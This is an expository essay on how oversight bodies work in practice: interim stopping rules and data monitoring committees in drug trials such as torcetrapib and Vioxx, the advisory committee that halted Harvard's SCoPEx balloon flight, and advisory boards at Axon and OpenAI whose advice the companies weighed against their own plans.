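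A committee that meets often will sometimes see an alarming difference that is only luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if two equally good treatments would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. That threshold limits false alarms to 5% only if the data are tested once. If a committee tests the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, it will raise a false alarm in about 14% of trials where the treatments do not differ. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but each test includes all the patients from earlier tests, so the results tend to agree. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same pattern, with false alarm rates above 8% for two tests and above 11% for four.

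*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives an example of this from a simulated trial in which both treatments had a 30% chance of success. About two-fifths of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a significant difference of 11 percentage points. The difference had not been significant with one patient fewer in each group. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but with many more patients this was a difference of only 4.5 points, well within the range of chance.

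The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early looks. Several methods do this, and they differ in how they spread the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm over the trial. The Pocock method uses the same stricter threshold at every look. The Haybittle–Peto method sets a very strict threshold for every early look and leaves the final one at 5%, so the four early looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a false alarm.

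The O'Brien–Fleming method starts extremely strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. The test statistic, which measures the difference between the groups in standard errors, must exceed about 2.04 × √(5/k) at the kth of five looks. That is 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary single test. The table gives the p-value that a result must fall below at each look.

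| Look | No correction | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| False alarms overall | About 14% | 5% | Slightly over 5% | 5% |

A trial in Brazil used a boundary of this kind while testing whether mechanically removing the clot helped stroke patients. The investigators had planned a first interim analysis after a quarter of the patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, below the preset threshold of 0.0125, so the monitoring board recommended stopping and the investigators stopped enrolling. When they added the patients who had joined in the meantime, the estimated benefit barely changed.

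Results from trials stopped early don't always hold up. In a large trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the board recommended stopping after 23 months because the drug worked so well when combined with aspirin. Rivaroxaban alone had also looked slightly better than aspirin then, but by the time the investigators published, that difference had faded and was no longer significant. Drexel and colleagues warn that trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because committees are most likely to stop when chance has made the results unusually good.

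Drexel and colleagues and Ciolino and colleagues both insist that these boundaries are guidelines and that a committee should consider everything it knows before it recommends anything, which makes the system less automatic than it first appears. This is sensible, because the boundaries in the table test only whether a difference is real, and the committee still has to judge whether a reduction in strokes is worth an increase in bleeding.

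### Torcetrapib, December 2006

Pfizer expected torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, to prevent heart attacks. The main trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of coronary events. All of them received Lipitor, the company's best-selling cholesterol drug, and half also received torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that torcetrapib increased HDL by 72% and cut LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%.

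Pfizer hired a board of independent scientists to compare the two groups in its torcetrapib trial every month until the trial's planned end in 2009, according to a news report reposted by Global Action on Aging (2006). In November 2006 the board officially told Pfizer that there was no reason to stop (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). Its next review found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. Pfizer received the board's analysis late on Friday 1 December and by 4 p.m. on Saturday had told the FDA that it was suspending the trial, Patient Care Online reported. Pfizer then abandoned the drug.

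If torcetrapib had made no difference, each of those 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split as uneven as 82 to 51 would occur less than 1% of the time. That is strong evidence, but it would not have met the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 0.001 for an early look at the data. Committees are generally willing to stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit, because their first duty is to the patients in the trial.

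In a *BMJ* editorial, the cardiologists Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton called it "simplistic" to conclude that the board waited too long because 31 more people had died in one group than in the other. PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) summarises their argument. Differences between groups come and go as a trial proceeds, and nothing known about how torcetrapib worked had suggested serious harm. Stopping at the first bad month might have denied a useful drug to a very large number of people. The argument is sound, but it means that board members must sometimes watch more people die in one group than in the other and say nothing until they are reasonably sure.

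Pfizer also had little reason to resist. Its drug was meant to save lives, but a large trial indicated that patients taking it were more likely to die. Regulators were unlikely to approve it after that, and each further month would have cost money and might have led to more deaths. The quick halt is good evidence that the information reached the company promptly, but weaker evidence that a board can make a company act against its wishes.

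### Vioxx, September 2004

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was already on the market when a monitoring board recommended ending one of its trials. The company was testing whether three years on the drug would prevent bowel polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, report that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The risk was nearly twice as high on Vioxx after allowing for the time patients spent in the trial. Ten patients died in each group.

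The external board and the steering committee for Merck's Vioxx trial recommended stopping it. Merck heard from the board on 23 September 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck called the FDA on the 27th, met officials the next day, and on the 30th ended the trial and announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx from sale. Its shares fell 27% that day.

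The safety board recommended only halting the trial, which was due to finish about two months later. Merck itself made the much larger decision to withdraw the drug, though people often remember the board as having forced it off the market. François Bertrand, an executive at Merck's Canadian subsidiary, told the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ (2004), that the company withdrew the drug because of the kind of harm involved and because patients could take other drugs instead.

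Bresalier and colleagues state that the trial had no formal stopping rule, so the results did not cross a preset line either. The board met regularly, received figures from a statistician who knew which patients were taking the drug, and used its own judgment. The FDA later explained that the trial had not stopped sooner because the results for the first 18 months showed no increase in risk. A formal rule would probably have made little difference in that period, since there was no gap between the groups to detect.

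An earlier warning had come from another trial, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, and found about five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx. Bruce Psaty of the University of Washington told the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 that this trial's monitoring board had known of the result in December 1999. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Psaty and another witness found that implausible, because aspirin, which should protect the heart better, reduces heart attacks by far less than the difference in the trial. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question, and Vioxx stayed on sale for almost five more years.

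A monitoring committee has authority over only one trial. It can protect the participants and report important findings to the sponsor, but the company and the regulator decide what happens to the drug elsewhere. This limit mattered little for torcetrapib, which nobody was taking outside a trial, but it mattered more for Vioxx because millions of people were.

### A threshold can protect the drug

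David Graham, an FDA safety officer who testified at the same hearing, thought strict boundaries could do harm. His example was Serevent, an asthma inhaler. A British study had suggested that it might increase asthma deaths, and the FDA asked the manufacturer for a large trial. According to Graham, an interim analysis of that trial found an increase in serious complications that would have been statistically significant if the data had been tested only once. Because the investigators had planned an early look, the result had to meet a stricter threshold, and it did not. The monitoring board wrote that the data were trending in a bad direction but that patients were joining too slowly for a definitive answer. The manufacturer cancelled the trial, and the inhaler stayed on the market.

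Graham told the senators that demanding 95% certainty did not protect Americans: "What it does, is it protects the drug." He had a point, because correcting for repeated looks at the data makes it harder to declare a difference in either direction. This protects patients from ineffective drugs, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to a drug that may be killing them.

But dropping the correction would bring back the false alarms, which can take a good asthma treatment away from people who need it. The usual compromise is to set different thresholds for harm and benefit. Drexel and colleagues say that somewhat weaker evidence is normally enough to stop for harm, and that a worrying signal can end an entire drug programme without reaching conventional significance. They describe a trial of rivaroxaban in patients with new heart valves, whose board noticed excess bleeding and a bad trend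 in March 2018 and kept watching. No formula could have determined exactly how long the board should wait. By August it had firm evidence of excess deaths and clots, and the investigators stopped the trial.

Committees can also limit a halt to the patients who seem to be at risk. In May 2022 the committee overseeing a British trial of high-dose steroids for Covid-19 recommended that it stop recruiting patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen, because of safety concerns. The committee encouraged the investigators to keep recruiting patients who needed ventilation, and they did so until their funding ended in March 2024, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*. A funder's pause on a whole field of virus research looks crude by comparison, but the committee had results for each type of patient, which the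 funder lacked.

### How often sponsors obey

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often sponsors follow advice to stop, and trial reports often omit the information needed for one. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found that many trials in children that ended early did not report whether a committee existed or what part it played in the decision. *A genomic-led strategy to anticipate drug safety effects* found that 269 of the 17,614 trials in a database had ended early mainly over safety. Safety halts therefore happen regularly, but this figure does not show how many followed a committee's advice or how many other trials continued despite such advice.

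Sponsors formally keep a great deal of control over trials. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a comparison of the protocols and consent forms for 42 trials, found that in 23 of them the sponsor could stop for any reason. In 8 the sponsor could clearly review the data during the trial, in 14 it clearly could not, and in the other 20 the documents were unclear. A company may therefore end a trial that its committee wants to continue. Little has been published on the case that matters for a halt recommendation, in which the sponsor continues after the committee has said to stop.

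The closest documented case, described in *The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009), is a trial of anatibant, a drug for patients with severe head injuries. A Swiss company, Xytis, sponsored and paid for the trial, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran it. On 1 November 2007 the monitoring board, worried by unblinded results for 140 patients, disclosed some of those results to the trial's steering committee. The committee suspended recruitment until the board could examine data on all 228 patients enrolled by then.

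That review took seven months, because Xytis and the School went to court. The High Court in London granted an injunction that barred the steering committee and the monitoring board from deciding or recommending that the trial should end. The company that packed the drug gave Xytis the code showing which patients had received it, and Xytis ran three unblinded analyses of its own. In March 2008 the court dismissed all claims against the School and lifted the injunctions. The board saw the full data on 6 June and concluded that recruitment could resume, but the sponsor withdrew its funding and the trial ended.

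The case shows that the usual arrangement can break down before the board makes a formal recommendation. For several months a court order prevented independent experts from recommending a halt, and the sponsor could see results that the trial was designed to hide from it. Recruitment stayed suspended throughout, so the legal fight did not expose any new patients to the drug. The board never advised the sponsor to stop, and in the end it favoured continuing. The final figures were ambiguous, with serious adverse events in 26% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

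The fight probably broke out because the evidence was unclear. When the harm is as plain as it was with torcetrapib, the sponsor also has an interest in following the committee's advice. Only a case where the advice and the sponsor's interests conflict would test the committee's real power, and companies have strong reasons to keep such disagreements private.

### What refusal would cost

A sponsor that ignored its committee would have several other parties to deal with, starting with the regulator. A company runs a large trial mainly to get permission to sell a drug, and regulators are unlikely to trust results from a trial that continued against its own monitors' advice. Both Pfizer and Merck told the FDA within days.

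A sponsor could overrule a five-member committee in private, but to continue the trial it would also need the cooperation of doctors and ethics boards it does not control. Merck's polyp trial ran at 108 centres in 29 countries, each with approval from an ethics board. The doctors at those centres would have had to keep giving the drug to their patients. Any of them who learned of the recommendation could have stopped, and an ethics board could have withdrawn its approval.

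Liability adds to the pressure. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes large payments and steep falls in sales after such reactions came to light. A company usually defends itself by saying it did not know about the danger at the time. It can no longer say this once a monitoring committee has recommended a halt, and anyone injured afterwards can show the recommendation to a jury.

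Most of these penalties would exist without the charter, but the charter sets when they start to apply. The company may not know about a worrying trend until the committee reports it, and after that it can expect others to find out that it knew. Independence matters because a committee whose members are close to the company may never make a recommendation that would bring these penalties if refused. Jensen and Hampton wanted board members to have no financial interest in the outcome, and investigators later found that the chairman of the board for one important Vioxx trial did have one.

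### The balloon that stayed on the ground

Scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), led by researchers at Harvard and supported in part by Bill Gates, was meant to release a tiny amount of material about 20 kilometres up and measure the effects. As a first step, the team planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021 to test its winch, propellers, power supply and communications. The balloon would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them.

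Harvard set up an advisory committee to study the project's social and ethical aspects, and the researchers gave it an unusual amount of power. The *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* promised that the team would not go ahead without a formal recommendation from the committee to Harvard's management authorising the flight. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also called the committee's approval a "basic prerequisite" in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University*.

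A drug trial continues unless its committee objects, so delay or disagreement among the members favours the sponsor. Delay instead favoured the opponents of the Harvard balloon flight, which needed its committee's agreement to go ahead. On paper, this made the Harvard committee stronger than a drug trial committee, and much stronger than a company ethics board that can only advise.

The opposition came from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia. They objected mainly to the June flight's purpose, since the flight itself posed little physical danger. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on planned SCoPEx test flight* pointed out that the equipment test was meant to prepare for releasing particles later. Opponents also argued that the project violated the Saami people's right to free, prior and informed consent, a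 standard in the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* quotes the head of a Swedish conservation group calling for a permanent stop everywhere.

On 31 March 2021 the space corporation called the flight off. Goering (2021) reported that advocacy groups credited pressure from the Saami and from environmentalists. The advisory committee separately recommended that Harvard suspend all equipment flights in Sweden until the committee could make a final recommendation based on "robust and inclusive public engagement" there (Fountain and Flavelle, 2021). AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported that the committee expected a delay until 2022.

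Harvard did not contest the decision. The Harvard Crimson reported that the space corporation described its cancellation as made "in agreement with Harvard", and the researchers kept their promise not to fly without approval. But the corporation's withdrawal also left them without a launch site in Sweden, so it is unclear whether they would have obeyed a refusal from their committee alone. The Swedish state owns the corporation, which may have made it more sensitive to Swedish opinion than Harvard was.

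The balloon did not fly in 2022 or afterwards. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Frank Keutsch, the chemist who led the project, was no longer pursuing it. The suspension, which the committee had expected to last about a year, became permanent because the people who wanted to do the experiment stopped trying. Nobody had decided to make it permanent, no study had found the flight unsafe, and no new rule had replaced the halt.

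### What can be written down beforehand

The trials only partly support the idea that measured harms can be specified in advance and questions of consent cannot. A threshold for deaths is easy to write because everyone agrees on how to count them, and the comparison group shows how many to expect without the drug. But Merck's polyp trial and the anatibant trial both ran without formal stopping rules. Shakur and colleagues explain that the anatibant trial had none because the drug might have harmed patients in too many different ways to list beforehand. Torcetrapib killed people by a mechanism that nobody had predicted.

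A threshold works only for a danger that somebody has thought of and found a way to measure. This limit also applies to the thresholds AI companies set for releasing a model. For other dangers, the sponsor can decide in advance who will look at the evidence, how often, with what access, and to whom they will report. Merck had settled these questions before September 2004, and that was enough for the board to act on a result that no rule had described.

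Terms for consent can also be agreed in advance, but the SCoPEx team did this only in part. It had named a committee and promised to wait for its approval, but had not settled which people in Sweden had to be consulted, whether any of them could refuse, or how the committee would know when the consultation was sufficient. Those questions are hard, but settling them does not require measuring public opinion. Before it chose Kiruna, Harvard could have promised not to fly there if the Saami Council said no, which would have been as definite as any statistical boundary and considerably easier to apply.

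The researchers might well have refused to make that promise, because it would have given an outside body a veto over a flight that released nothing. Others would have objected that the council could not speak for everyone affected by an attempt to cool the whole planet. Some opponents would have rejected any procedure that might end in a launch. Sponsors and monitoring committees rarely have such disagreements about who is entitled to decide, because both accept that a drug that kills more patients than it saves should not be sold.

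Even people who disagree that deeply can agree in advance on what happens if the question is not settled. Harvard's researchers had agreed that the balloon would stay on the ground in that case, and it did. But they had set no deadline for the committee's answer, and the project ended three years later.

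## Company advisory boards: Axon and OpenAI

Axon consulted outside experts about Taser-armed drones, and OpenAI consulted them about erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Neither company promised to wait for the experts' approval, as Harvard's researchers had promised their committee before flying their balloon. Members of these company boards can advise, resign, and publish their views if their terms allow it. In both cases the advisers opposed something the chief executive wanted, and the company carried on. Both companies later put the products aside, though the advice alone did not stop either one. Neither product appears to have reached customers by late 2026.

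### What the companies offered their advisers

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. By 2022 it had 13 members, with backgrounds in computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Axon had committed to consulting the board, which could publish reports and whose members heard about products long before the public did. Nine members wrote in their Policing Project resignation statement that they had valued learning what police suppliers were "thinking about producing in the future", partly because they could inform legislators and activists.

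OpenAI made weaker public commitments to its advisers than Axon did. On 14 October 2025 it announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members came from fields such as psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. In OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. To show how the arrangement would work, it gave the example of parental controls, where individual members had already helped it choose which controls to build first and how to word messages to parents of a distressed teenager. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", the company added. It did not mention any right for the council to publish its advice, or any duty on OpenAI to consult the council before a launch.

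Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Axon members' statement covers pay, so it is hard to tell whether any adviser had a financial reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI had already given another panel more power than its well-being panel. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2024 the company gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay new launches until safety concerns had been dealt with. OpenAI chose not to give its well-being panel similar stopping powers, which panels overseeing some experiments also have. It may have thought a veto was less suited to questions about how adults spend their time than to questions about whether a model was dangerous.

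### Face recognition, 2019

Police forces wanted body cameras that could identify the people in front of them. In its first report, in 2019, the Axon board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify this use. Studies had found biased results by race, gender and age, and the software matched faces less accurately in live video than in posed photographs.

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice. He agreed that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, and Axon announced it would not sell the feature on its body cameras "at this time".

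The board deserves much of the credit for Axon's pause on selling face recognition. Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that pressure from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice also pushed Axon and large technology companies to pause their sales. The advice also suited Axon's interests fairly well, because a camera that pointed officers towards the wrong people would have caused trouble for the company as well as for those people.

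Axon did not say when its promise would end or under what conditions. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding when the technology had become good enough. The halt covered only products, and Smith later wrote that Axon "never stopped working" on the question and had continued research in its laboratories.

### The armed drone, 2022

Axon first told the board about the Taser-armed drone more than a year before the board voted 8–4 against a pilot. At that time, the drone was meant only as an alternative to police gunfire. Board members worried that police would misuse the drone, that having it would lead them to use force more often, and that it would harm over-policed communities most. The majority knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need. They had also begun writing a public report.

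On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was beginning to develop a drone system for schools. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones that would sit in school ceilings in housings like smoke detectors. After a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly one at the attacker. If its Taser darts failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with the drone.

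Smith had been promoting this idea since at least 2019, when he described it in a book, but he had never put it to the board. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who had chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the members.

Smith announced on Sunday 5 June that Axon was pausing the project, three days after he had announced the drone. He knew of at least some resignations by then, because his announcement expressed regret that some members had decided to leave. The nine members published their statement the next day. News reports often reverse this order, which makes it look as though the published resignations forced him to stop. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but Smith also faced plenty of criticism from other people, and nobody can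 separate the two effects.

Smith complained that the members had left before Axon "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". This is hard to accept, because they had discussed armed drones with the company for over a year, and they hadn't discussed drones in schools because Axon hadn't asked them to. Smith was more candid in another part of his response, reported by Government Fleet, where he acknowledged that a passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly".

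### What became of the drone

Like the promise on face recognition, the pause had no terms. The former members tried to supply some in the report they published in January 2023. Their recommendations, which Axon had no obligation to follow, were that any such drone meet thresholds for accuracy and safety, that local lawmakers approve its use, and that a human always make the decision to use force.

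Axon had returned to the idea of armed drones by the spring of 2023. In a statement that April, it described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a longer-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already developed a distraction device, as loud as a semi-automatic rifle, for some of its machines. In September an Axon spokesman told The Markup that the company had no armed drone for sale but was still exploring the concept in its research and development.

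The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a shareholder proposal to end the work, arguing that the announcement showed a "tremendous failure" of Axon's self-governance. Axon replied that it estimated police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings in a *Washington Post* database. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. Axon should have published the analysis, because if the figure were even roughly right, it would be a strong argument for at least testing the original police version of the drone.

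The September 2023 email appears to be the company's last clear public statement about the armed drone. Since then Axon has sold Sky-Hero's machines to American police forces for looking inside buildings before anyone enters. DroneLife (2025) quotes Karl Schultz, who expected that officers would normally stay outside within a year or two. Axon's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists Taser devices and drones in separate product categories. A Taser-armed drone does not seem to be on the market, more than four years after Smith announced that development had begun, but Axon has not announced that it has given up the idea. It may simply have found that the engineering was difficult or that there were few customers.

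### A board with less independence

Axon replaced the ethics board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. According to The Markup, the council advises on a "limited number of products per year" and an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 the council's operating principles and any reports it had written were not on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon would not make council members available for interviews.

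Axon still presents the council as part of how the company is run. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the council as giving directors insight into responsible technology and helping with training and product review. This work is useful, but most of it is about how to build a product well, while the old board had also asked whether Axon should build certain products at all.

Axon's revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025, and its results show no sign that customers punished it for losing the board. Police departments choose their equipment for many reasons, and evidently most do not require an ethics board's approval.

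### Face recognition returns, December 2025

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the Edmonton Police Service in Canada announced the first trial of the company's face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers wore cameras that checked faces against those of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and 724 others wanted on warrants for serious crimes.

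The police planned to run the trial only in daylight and only until the end of December. The software searched for faces once an officer switched the camera to active recording, which officers were supposed to do when responding to a call or starting an investigation. According to Malwarebytes, it captured people within roughly four feet and deleted images that matched nobody on the list. Officers received no alerts, and trained reviewers examined possible matches later.

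This design protected people from being stopped in the street because of a software error, but it also limited what the trial could show. The trial could test how well the software matched faces outdoors in a northern winter. It could not test whether the technology made officers safer, which was its stated purpose, because officers received no warnings. It also could not show how an armed officer would behave after a camera wrongly identified somebody as dangerous, which is probably the most serious risk.

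Smith (2025) gave the company's reasons in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that it had since become significantly more accurate and the rules for overseeing it clearer. He described the Edmonton trial as "not a launch" but early field research to find out what safeguards a product would need. He added that the company had drawn on insights from its new council, but he did not say what the council had advised.

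Smith also cited surveys in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74% thought it could help solve crimes faster. These surveys are weak support for the trial because the Edmonton cameras were not being used to find missing people, and only about a tenth of the people on the two lists were wanted on a warrant for a serious crime. The rest were listed because police had flagged them as dangerous or likely to escape.

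Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but he objected to the secrecy. He wanted Axon to publish its laboratory evaluations, because his board had based its 2019 advice on poor reliability and outsiders could not check how much reliability had improved. He also thought that elected lawmakers should make such decisions, and that Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead".

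Axon's position is partly reasonable, because the board had objected to particular faults in the technology, and a company that fixes them should be able to ask again. But only Axon had seen the laboratory evidence and decided that it was good enough. The company also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect accuracy, and that the effect can be worse for people with darker skin, which was one of the original concerns. Smith had promised to communicate each stage of the work clearly, but Axon declined to name the firm that supplied the face-matching software.

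Competitors had not forced Axon to test face recognition. Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor in body cameras, told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Motorola did not rule out doing so later, and a successful trial by Axon, the market leader, would make abstaining harder.

### The dispute over the trial, and the missing results

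Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day they announced the trial. She said she had to review it before they started, because the law made no exception for pilot projects. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but did not require them to wait for her answer, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. McLeod warned that a month-long trial might be over before she finished her review.

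In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* identified the supplier as Corsight AI, whose technology Israel's forces have reportedly used for mass surveillance in Gaza. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and the police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks. It is unclear whether they got the extension. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software for live face recognition after an assessment indicated possible demographic bias.

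The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection because it was only a test. Its chair, Ben Henderson, expected the police to report on the trial before going further. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies surveillance technology, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (*Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, Citizen Lab, 2026). She also argued that it had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed.

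A year after the trial began, no results appear to be public, so Axon's claim that the technology is now ready for real streets rests on tests that only the company has seen.

### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI's disagreement with its advisers began on the day it introduced them. Within hours, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. The post surprised and annoyed some of his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He presented the feature, soon known as adult mode, as a way of treating adults like adults.

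OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026. All the members reportedly objected. They feared people would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they expected minors to get past any age check. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to proceed.

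This account comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which relied on insiders, and from other outlets that summarised its story. The council has published no statement, and OpenAI has released no record of the meeting. It is also unclear whether the council formally voted. The Decoder describes both a unanimous vote and members who "unanimously pushed back", while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning. People who talk to reporters about such a meeting are often unhappy with the decision and may remember the most striking remarks best. But several details, including the repeated delays, match what OpenAI has confirmed, and the company's published replies did not dispute that the council had objected.

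One of the council's predictions was easy to check. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking everybody for identification. At one point, its system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have opened the feature to roughly 12 million of them. Many would never have looked for it, but a safeguard that fails for 12 million children is not doing its job. OpenAI answered that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none could be foolproof. (Another report put the error rate at about 10%, apparently for users in general.)

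OpenAI also struggled to control what its models wrote. It had trained them to avoid sexual material and now had to train them to produce it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. When engineers used data that included sexual content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. OpenAI planned to launch only erotic text, without images, voice or video.

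Some employees also had doubts. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about the feature. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and followed a separate allegation, which she denies. Whatever the reason, the timing may have made other employees more careful about what they said. Council members had outside jobs and could speak more freely, but apparently none did so in public.

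### From December to "indefinitely"

Altman first promised adult mode for December 2025, and OpenAI then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again to focus on products that mattered to more users. It said it still believed in the principle but that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Futurism. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

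OpenAI has not cancelled the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. Protecting younger users also remains difficult. In October, the campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version with added protections, and found that the protections did not work as promised, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026).

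By June 2026, OpenAI's page on the council listed six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were no longer listed, and the page didn't explain why. By August, Johansen was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may have far more influence over products in that job than she had on the council. But the possibility of being hired also gives the remaining advisers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

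### What moved the companies

OpenAI's council probably had little direct effect. The company missed its December date before the January meeting, so the objections raised there cannot explain the first delay. It kept working towards a launch after the meeting. By late March it had several other reasons to stop. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI had just told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business. The filters and the age check also did not work well enough.

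OpenAI was also cutting back more generally. In the same week, it closed Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. The well-being council is not known to have opposed Sora, so Sora's closure suggests that adult mode would have been at risk that week even if every adviser had liked it. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive.

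The advice may still have mattered indirectly. The council's warning reached the press only weeks before OpenAI shelved the feature, and investors were likely to remember the "suicide coach" remark, particularly with the lawsuits pending. OpenAI said publicly that it needed to study emotional attachment, which was close to the council's own concern. It may have given that reason because it was persuaded, because the reason sounded better than low expected profits, or both. The evidence does not show which.

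Axon's decisions are easier to compare than OpenAI's because there are more of them. The company seems to have taken its board's advice when it also had other reasons to wait. In 2019 the board persuaded Axon to stop work on a technology that performed poorly and that the public was turning against. In 2022 the board's vote against the pilot made no visible difference, and Axon retreated only when advisers resigned and the public reacted badly. By 2025 the technology had improved, political pressure had eased and the independent board no longer existed. Axon then resumed the work it had stopped in 2019.

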